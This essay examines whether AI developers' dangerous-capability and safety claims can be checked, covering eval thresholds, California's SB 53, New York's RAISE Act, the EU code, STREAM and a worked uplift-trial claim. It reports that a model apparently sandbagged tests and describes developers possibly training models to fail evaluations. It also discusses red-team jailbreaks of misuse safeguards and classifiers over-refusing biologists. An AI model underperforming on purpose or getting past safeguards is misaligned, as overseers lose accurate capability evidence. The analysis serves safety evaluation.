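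Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, had made a more general version of this complaint in June 2025. He argued in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that developers reported strong scores and concluded that their models were safe, without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion or what would change their minds.

OpenAI wrote that its o3 model was "on the cusp" of being able to help novices meaningfully with known biological threats. Of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, o3 scored near the maximum on one and matched or beat human experts on the other three. A reader might well have concluded that o3 could already give novices meaningful help, and OpenAI did not explain why it thought otherwise. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's Deep Research tool solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking challenges. OpenAI judged that this was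 not enough to indicate dangerous capability but did not say what score would be.

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous weapons capabilities because the model did not "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottlenecks. If that criterion is taken literally, a model that got people through every bottleneck half the time would also pass. DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human scores. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether DeepMind thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger.

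Anthropic cleared Claude Sonnet 4 but not Claude Opus 4. It mentioned thresholds for many tests, but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones its verdict depended on. Stein-Perlman called two of them absurd, including the unreachable one for its planning trial. He also found that, for an earlier model, Anthropic had declared one biology benchmark saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. It later reported that the Claude 4 models scored below the threshold on that benchmark, without mentioning that it had retired it. If a developer drops a test when a model scores above the threshold and brings it back when a model scores below, the test can't count against a claim of safety.

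His other main criticism was that developers' tests didn't bring out everything their models could do. A low score supports a claim of safety only if a dangerous model would have scored higher under the same conditions, and often it might not have. On part of a benchmark for AI research, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's test and 0.51 in an earlier test by METR. DeepMind raised the score of one of its own models from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Even a model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries.

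The most extreme case was Meta, which concluded from low scores that its models were not much use for hacking. When other researchers let the models use tools and reason step by step, the score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that the models weren't dangerous, but a much more capable model would also have scored low on Meta's test.

Defenders of the developers can reply that high thresholds are reasonable because tests are short and well defined, whereas a real attack or research project takes months and depends on memory, judgement and recovery from mistakes. A model could therefore beat experts on every test and still be of little practical help. This is plausible, and the laboratory trial in which novices with AI did no better on the main outcome gives it some support. But if high scores are weak evidence of practical help, the developer is left without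 evidence from those tests. It is also hard to see how the tests could then have separated Sonnet 4 from Opus 4. Stein-Perlman himself acknowledges that some of the developers' decisions may have been better justified than their summaries suggested.

Some of the critique is now out of date. In the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic stated what it would count as a "notable" result on each biology test. The table lists some of these criteria.

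| Test | Notable result | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' ratings of the model's help, from 0 to 4, for known weapons | Median of at least 2 | 2 |
| The same ratings, for novel weapons | A 4 from at least a third of the experts, and from no fewer than three | No expert gave a 4 |
| Protocol for recovering a virus, with 18 possible critical failures | Fewer than 1.8 failures on average | 4.3 |
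| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | At least 0.221, the experts' average | 0.574 |
| Designing RNA sequences and predicting their function | Above the 75th percentile of human participants, then above the best of them | Passed the first mark but not the second |

This provides much of what Stein-Perlman asked for. The mark for novel weapons is especially good, because it specifies a result that the experts could have produced but didn't. However, Anthropic published the marks together with the results, so readers can't confirm that it chose the marks first. Calling a result "notable" also doesn't commit Anthropic to changing its verdict. Mythos Preview passed the first mark on the RNA test, which Anthropic regards as an early indicator for novel weapons, and the verdict on novel weapons stayed the same.

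### Verdicts that did change

In 2025, several developers stopped claiming that their best models lacked dangerous biological capabilities, which is the strongest evidence against the suspicion that they would write "low risk" about any model. In May, Anthropic announced that it could not rule out such capabilities in Claude Opus 4 and released it with stronger safeguards. By September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had also acknowledged that their most capable models might be dangerous in this way and said they were adding protections.

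Anthropic's test results appear to have affected its decisions. Opus 4 came close to the limit in the planning trial and Sonnet 4 did not, and Anthropic treated them differently. OpenAI's statement in April 2025 that o3 was "on the cusp" was a prediction, and it also looks better in hindsight. The phrase would have meant nothing if every later model had also been "on the cusp", but within months OpenAI was treating a newer system as High in biology.

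These changes show that the earlier verdicts had some content, since the same companies gave them up as their models improved. The changes also had drawbacks for the companies, because classifiers refuse some legitimate requests from biologists and the Critical cyber threshold later slowed OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra.

However, a claim is easier to withdraw when a company can respond by adding a filter. All four companies could admit that a model might be dangerous and still release it by relying on safeguards. Their claims about those safeguards also needed checking. Anthropic and OpenAI published evidence that their classifiers resisted attack, while DeepMind and xAI disclosed very little about theirs.

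Admitting that a model could automate AI research would place greater demands on a developer. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's policy indicates that by the time a model can do this, the company plans to have completed ambitious projects to protect its models from the world's best-resourced attackers, and to keep and analyse logs of all critical AI development. Mowshowitz thinks the company is not close to finishing these measures. A developer's willingness to change its verdict on biology is therefore only modest evidence that it would change its verdict on AI research.

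### Can "cannot rule out" be wrong?

When developers changed their verdicts, they usually said only that they could not rule out danger. This is a claim about their evidence rather than about the model, so later findings about the model cannot refute it.

A statement that a developer "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability can be checked if the developer defines "rule out". If the published threshold is 0.6, for example, only a score below 0.6 rules out the capability, and anyone with the scores can verify the statement. Without a definition, a cautious developer could say "cannot rule out" about even a very weak model, and a careless one could avoid saying it about any model.

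A definition that is too strict for the available tests can also make the phrase useless. In the invented example, even a score below the threshold left a 2.4% chance that the model was dangerous. If "rule out" meant getting this chance below 1%, the developer could not rule out danger with that test whatever the score. The verdict would always be the same, so it would have a likelihood ratio of 1, just like a verdict that is always "low".

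If "cannot rule out" triggers safeguards, overusing the phrase is safer than underusing it, because unnecessary safeguards annoy customers but missing ones may expose the public to a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people make known weapons, and applied strong safeguards anyway. The precise verdict mattered less because the safeguards did not depend on it.

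Using "unable to rule out" in one area and not in another seems harder to defend. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 had scored above the threshold meant to rule out equivalence to an entry-level researcher. Anthropic could have applied its 2025 standard for biology, written that it was unable to rule out this equivalence, and treated the model accordingly. Instead, it turned to a survey. Anthropic could answer that it knows far more about AI research than about bioweapons, because its staff do AI research every day. This is a fair reason for more confidence, but the company should then say in advance what its staff would have to observe to change its mind.

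### Honest revision or a moved threshold

Developers have to replace a test once every recent model passes it, because it can no longer distinguish between them. A company that kept its old thresholds for the sake of consistency would learn nothing. But a company protecting a favourite conclusion would also replace a test just after a model had passed it.

Popper faced the same difficulty with scientific theories. Scientists can always rescue a theory from a bad result by adding an assumption, and sometimes they are right to. Popper accepted such an assumption only if it made the theory easier to refute. This rule works well for safety claims. If a developer replaces a saturated test, more possible results should count against its new claim than against the old one.

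Replacing a score of 0.6 with a survey whose lowest answer was "<50%" made it harder for a result to count against the claim. The measure of acceleration was an improvement, because it could have shown a steady trend and didn't. Anthropic's four explanations then undid some of that improvement, though the productivity argument added a number that others can dispute.

Anthropic also reinterpreted a threshold stated in words. Under its policy in April, the threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams create novel weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that on "a very literal reading" Mythos Preview and many other models already did so, simply by making people more productive. It set this reading aside because it had meant help like that of a world-leading expert. It said it would probably revise the policy, and did so in May.

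Going by the wording alone, a strict critic could accurately say that the model had crossed the threshold and that Anthropic moved it. But the literal reading was a poor one, since it would have covered a good search engine, and the May wording is easier to test. Anthropic also disclosed the problem itself. However, it did not explain how much help it had in mind until the document in which it cleared a model that failed the literal test. In June, Anthropic described its verdict on Claude Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", so the meaning of the words mattered more with each release.

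Mowshowitz writes that he now takes such thresholds seriously but not literally. If a model crosses one in a way that seems harmless, he expects the developer to change the threshold or ignore the event. If a model seems plainly dangerous without technically crossing one, he expects the developer to act as if it had. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions this way. He would still like them to honour thresholds that prove inconvenient, because the original idea was for companies to commit in advance to what they would do if a threshold was crossed. He accepts that rules must sometimes become more lenient, since otherwise nobody would dare to write strict ones, but he wants a much higher bar for changing them when a release is pending.

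By August, Mowshowitz reports, Anthropic had a new test of automated research called CoBench. It measures how often a model can find the root cause of problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved, excluding those that Mythos Preview solves reliably. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85% could fully substitute for its research staff. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Mythos Preview 54.8%, and the company's strongest internal model 62.8%.

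This is a considerable improvement on the survey, because Anthropic named the 85% mark while its best model was still 22 points short. But finding the cause of a known problem is only part of research, so if a model reached 85%, Anthropic could argue, perhaps correctly, that the model still lacked the judgement to choose what to work on. The company could resolve this now by stating whether a score of 85% would change its verdict and, if not, which further result would.

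## How specific a claim can be, with a worked example

Developers rarely commit in advance to a result that would change their conclusion. Some of their reasons for keeping the wording broad are good.

### Reasons for broad wording

The most basic reason for vague conclusions is the lack of an accident record. Aviation regulators could start from about one serious accident per million flight hours. There is no such record for pandemics caused with a model's help, so any yearly probability of one rests heavily on judgement. That is a good reason to distrust an exact probability of catastrophe, but a much weaker reason to be vague about the steps that would have to come first. Developers can make exact claims about some of those steps, because researchers can count how many novices complete a laboratory task and time how long a skilled tester takes to get past a filter.

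A number can also look more exact than the evidence behind it. In their 2025 paper on confidence in safety cases, Barrett and colleagues had language models play a panel of experts so that other people could reproduce the probabilities. Rerunning the panel may well give similar numbers, but models trained on much the same text could all make the same mistake. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put credible numbers on confidence, though they think trying to do so improves a safety case.

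Stating confidence separately from the risk helps avoid false precision. For example, a weather forecaster can predict sun and add that such predictions have been right 19 times out of 20.

Secrecy is a more serious obstacle to specific claims about weapons, because a report that named the step at which most novices fail would show an attacker what to work on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, proposes that developers leave out the hazardous details, give them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from that body. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), several developers already share many details of their tests with outside organisations. Most of what makes a claim checkable isn't hazardous. For example, if a developer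 writes that its model raises science graduates' success rate by less than five percentage points, an attacker learns at most whether the model is worth trying.

Companies can also game a fixed threshold. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen, which manipulated the emissions testing of its diesel cars. An AI developer could train its model to do badly on the relevant test, or pick a task slightly too hard for it. But an exact limit is still useful. Outside researchers who measured the Volkswagen cars' exhaust on the road could compare it with the legal limit. If the law had required only "low" emissions, Volkswagen would have had little need to cheat. A developer can make gaming harder by publishing the limit and letting an outside body choose the test items and keep them secret.

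Finally, tests become obsolete, and somebody has to judge what should replace them. An expiry date solves most of this problem. If a claim lapses after six months, the developer can choose a better test for the next claim. It still has to use judgement, but it does so before seeing the new results, and it can't reinterpret the old ones.

### Greenblatt's case against safety cases

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, raises a different objection in *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He argues that writing a safety case has "bad epistemic effects" because it asks researchers to argue that a model is safe. He expects these effects to be worse at a company that would carry on even if it couldn't make a good case, since its staff would be under pressure to make the company look good.

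Greenblatt would rather have companies publish risk reports that gather the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments and interviews with staff. Independent experts would review the report and any redactions, and comment on the level of risk. He thinks the report itself wouldn't need to make a specific claim about that level.

Greenblatt also sets out the opposing argument. AI companies can hide evidence of danger or avoid looking for it. If they only have to report what they find, they will probably conclude that there is "no compelling evidence for risks", which sounds like permission to go ahead, whereas failing to make a required case for safety sounds like a reason to pause. Greenblatt agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but he expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases, and that pointing out the flaws wouldn't be enough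 to make anyone act.

Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt is describing safety cases done badly. In their field, engineers are supposed to collect evidence about risks throughout development, which is much of what he wants. They also accept qualitative arguments, as long as the hazards are clearly defined and somebody decides how much remaining risk to accept.

A claim can therefore be specific without containing a probability. For example, a developer might claim that no novice who used its model in a trial wrote a protocol that three virologists judged workable. One such protocol would refute the claim. Its meaning would be clear, but it would be a fairly weak claim, because even if all 40 novices in a trial failed, the true success rate could be as high as 7%.

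The Nimrod safety case supports Greenblatt's worry about motivated reasoning, since it was written to show that the aircraft was safe, which had already been assumed. He proposes leaving out the conclusion, but Anthropic's risk reports contain much of the evidence he asks for and still end in ratings such as "low". As long as companies draw conclusions, it is better that readers can check them. Stating what would refute a conclusion may also reduce the bias, because companies then have to imagine that the model is dangerous and work out how they would notice.

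### What laws and reporting standards require

Companies also have a legal reason to be vague, because a precise claim is easier to prove false. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) prohibits developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

SB 53 defines the harm quite precisely. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

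- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition would therefore exclude a criminal who used a model as an assistant and directed every step of a cyberattack, no matter how much damage the attack did.

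The law also provides part of a baseline by excluding information that is publicly available in much the same form from "a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore exclude information found in a textbook, but not information available only from a rival's chatbot. This prevents risk from gradually rising as each company compares its model only with its competitors' models. But the exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't settle how to count other help, such as working out why a particular experiment failed.

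SB 53 doesn't require developers to make claims specific enough to be proven wrong. It sets no tolerable probability of harm, and its term "material" is as open to interpretation as "significant". Large developers must publish a framework describing how they set their own capability thresholds. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, but a summary that concluded "the risk is low" could comply.

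The ban on misleading statements doesn't fill this gap. To show that "low" was false, a prosecutor would first have to establish what it meant. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic" in a different sense from the law, so the two sides could dispute whether its ratings address the kind of risk the law covers. A company that published a precise claim, its evidence and the conditions for withdrawing it would have a good argument that it acted in good faith, but a cautious lawyer would probably still recommend the vague version.

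New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not take effect until January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* confirms that the act uses California's definition of catastrophic risk. The amendment, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), contains the same ban on misleading statements, with the same exception for good faith.

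Under New York's law, a large developer that makes a misleading statement or fails to comply with its own framework will face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. This makes precise promises riskier. If a developer's framework said it would withdraw a refuted claim within a month, the state could fine it for taking two, but if the framework said only that it would respond "as appropriate", a violation would be much harder to prove. However, the law creates an office that can adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York could later ask for more definite claims.

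The European Union's code of practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the EU's AI Act, comes closer to requiring a claim that could be shown to be false. Under the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, companies that sign agree to define measurable risk tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier the model hasn't reached. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that they have to decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, rather than around the time of release. They must also leave a safety margin for problems such as tests that fail to bring out everything a model can do.

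The most useful requirement is that, before release, a company must explain to the EU's AI Office why the risks are acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions this justification "would no longer hold". If one of those conditions occurs, the company must update its report. Even if none does, it must generally update the report at least every six months for its most capable models.

These rules still leave companies a lot of room. The code sets no tolerable level of risk, and a company could define a tier so high that no model would reach it for years. Risk estimates may be qualitative, and the code's examples include "moderate" and "probability: unlikely". The AI Office receives the full report and can challenge a weak justification, but the public may see only a summary, so outsiders might never learn which conditions would undermine the justification. The Future of Life Institute's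 *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could demand information or recall models.

STREAM, a voluntary reporting standard, asks for the most explicit commitments. For full marks on one of its 28 criteria, a developer must state which scores would show that a dangerous capability is present or absent, and whether it chose them before running the test. Another criterion asks the developer to state "falsification" conditions for the report's overall conclusions, and to say whether it registered them in advance.

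In one of STREAM's example answers, a fictional developer has registered in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skills. A higher score would be only minor evidence that the skills were present and would require further testing. Anthropic's use of its 0.6 threshold for Claude Opus 4.6 has the same asymmetry, but readers of the STREAM example know in advance how the developer will treat a high score.

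STREAM grades only the reporting. A developer could get full marks for a clear account of a bad test, or of a model that turned out to be dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe.

### A safeguards claim with a deadline

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show what a more complete claim might look like. They imagine a developer whose assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm without safeguards. The top-level claim is that, with safeguards, the assistant adds no more than a threshold T of expected harm, which could be measured in deaths per year.

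The developer first pays a red team, a group of testers who try to get past the safeguards and obtain answers to a set of dangerous requests. It records how long each tester takes. When a tester would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds the time a real attacker would need to get a new account. It leaves the tester's account open because a ban would interrupt the search for weaknesses.

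These times feed into a model of how attackers behave. Suppose an attacker needs answers to 300 requests and would take 30 days to use them all without safeguards. If getting past the safeguards takes another 60 days in total, the attacker needs 90 days to make the same progress, and many attackers will give up before then. The expected harm per year is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage done by each success, p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The developer calculates this once with the safeguarded assistant and once with no assistant. The difference must stay below T.

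The table uses illustrative figures of ten attempts a year and 1,000 deaths per successful attempt. Half the attackers give up after one month and half persist for six months.

| Situation | Success after one month | Success after six months | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 1% | 50 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.1% | 3% | 155 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 600 |

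The safeguards reduce the added harm by about 80%, from 550 deaths a year to 105. A developer could easily describe them as "sufficient", but that claim would be false if the developer had set T at 100 deaths a year.

Clymer and colleagues also estimate how quickly the developer must respond if someone discovers a universal jailbreak, a simple method that makes the model answer any question as if it had no safeguards. In their simulation, risk crosses the threshold three months after the discovery, because a novice needs time to make use of the answers. The developer commits to fixing the problem or restricting access within one month of identifying the danger, which in the simulation leaves two months to notice it.

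This commitment makes the claim easier to check, because outsiders could compare the deadline with how long the company took to respond to past problems. The gap in Anthropic's weapons filters, for example, lasted 11 months. Clymer and colleagues' safety case also includes a subclaim that safeguards will stay in place throughout the deployment. If Anthropic had made that claim about its contractor platforms, the gap would have shown it was false, whatever the contractors intended.

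The example has large gaps. Clymer and colleagues don't give T a value, they call the one-month deadline arbitrary, and they describe their calculation as a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". As in Righetti's scenario, the result depends heavily on an estimate of how many people would try. The developer could choose cautious values throughout, but might then raise repeated false alarms. A one-month deadline is also too long for attacks that take only a few days. Still, a critic can object to a particular value and recalculate the risk, which is impossible with "sufficiently minimize".

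### Rewriting "no significant uplift"

The same approach can make "the model provides no significant uplift" checkable. The table builds up a claim about an imaginary Model M one part at a time, using illustrative numbers.

| Part | What the developer adds |
|---|---|
| Model and safeguards | Version 3 of Model M, with refusals and filters removed |
| Actor | Science graduates without laboratory training, working alone |
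| Task | Producing a named harmless virus from its genetic sequence within eight weeks, in an equipped laboratory |
| Baseline | The same kind of people with the internet but no AI models |
| Largest tolerable uplift | Less than five percentage points |
| Confidence | The whole 95% confidence interval is below five points, in a trial with 400 people per group |
| Expiry date | Six months after the trial, or sooner if an update raises the model's score on a named virology test by more than five points |
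| Results that would withdraw it | An independent trial of the same size doesn't meet the limit, or outside testers get version 3 to score over ten points higher on the virology test than the developer did |

In full, the claim might read:

> With its refusals and filters removed, version 3 of Model M adds less than five percentage points to the share of untrained science graduates who can produce the test virus within eight weeks, compared with the internet alone. A trial with 400 people per group supports this at 95% confidence. The claim lapses after six months, or when an update raises the model's virology score by more than five points. If an independent trial of the same size does not meet the limit, or if testers raise version 3's virology score by more than ten points, the developer will withdraw the claim and strengthen its safeguards within one month.

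This is too long for a headline, but the developer could publish a short version with the rest attached, as safety engineers do.

A claim based on testing without safeguards still holds if somebody finds a jailbreak or steals the model, but it will fail sooner as models improve. The developer would then need a second claim, about its safeguards, like the one Clymer and colleagues describe.

The five-point limit is the hardest part to justify. In Righetti's scenario, if harm rose in proportion, a gain that large among science graduates would mean about 6,000 added deaths a year, which few people would find tolerable. But testing a much stricter limit would require an impossibly large trial. A developer that would accept at most 120 added deaths a year would therefore also have to show that its safeguards prevent 98% of the harm. It should make clear that its safety conclusion depends on those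 safeguards as well as the uplift result.

The limit determines how many participants the trial needs. If 5% of people succeed unaided and the model adds nothing, a trial with 400 people per group has about a 90% chance of showing that uplift is below the five-point limit. If the true uplift were exactly five points, the trial would wrongly clear the model about one time in 40. This trial would need about five times as many participants as Hong and colleagues had.

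The withdrawal conditions could also force the developer to withdraw a true claim. Even if the model added nothing, an independent trial would fail to meet the limit about one time in ten. The developer could make this less likely by paying for a larger trial.

### Three possible trial results

The table tests the claim against three invented results, each with 400 people per group.

| Succeeded without the model | Succeeded with it | 95% interval for the uplift, in points | Rewritten claim |
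|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 32 | −0.4 to +6.4 | Not established |
| 2 | 10 | +0.3 to +3.7 | Supported |
| 20 | 60 | +5.9 to +14.1 | Contradicted |

With the first result, the developer could publish the original sentence, because the difference isn't statistically significant (p is about 0.09), but not the rewritten claim, because the interval extends past five points. The developer could recruit more people to narrow the interval, but only if it had set the rules for doing so in advance. If it kept adding people until the interval fell below five points, its chance of clearing a dangerous model would be higher than one in 40.

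In the second result, the uplift is statistically significant, but the whole interval is below the limit, so the rewritten claim holds. This isn't entirely reassuring, since five times as many people succeeded with the model as without it. In Righetti's scenario, a gain of two points would correspond to about 2,400 added deaths a year. A critic could reasonably say that the limit is too high and propose a ratio limit as well, such as a doubling. But only two people in the control group succeeded, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.1 to 23, and testing that limit would take a much larger trial.

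The third result contradicts the claim, so the developer would have to treat the model as having the capability. This would hold even if the developer argued, perhaps correctly, that the harmless virus was easier to produce than a dangerous one, because it chose that virus and published the limit before the trial. It could make that argument when it designed its next test.

### What the rewritten claim cannot establish

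Even a clear pass would apply only to untrained science graduates producing one virus in a laboratory equipped for them. Trained biologists might gain much more from the same model. An attacker would also have to obtain a dangerous sequence and release the virus, and the trial doesn't test either step. It also doesn't show how many people would attempt an attack.

The claim also assumes that the trial measured Model M's full ability. If the model underperformed on purpose throughout the trial, as OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra could do in tests, the result would be falsely reassuring. Outside testers might expose this by getting a higher virology score, but only if they found a way to bring out the model's full ability.

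Timing may be the biggest practical problem. The laboratory work alone takes eight weeks, and recruiting 800 people and analysing the results would add to that. A developer that released a new model every three months would often publish precise claims about a model it had already replaced.
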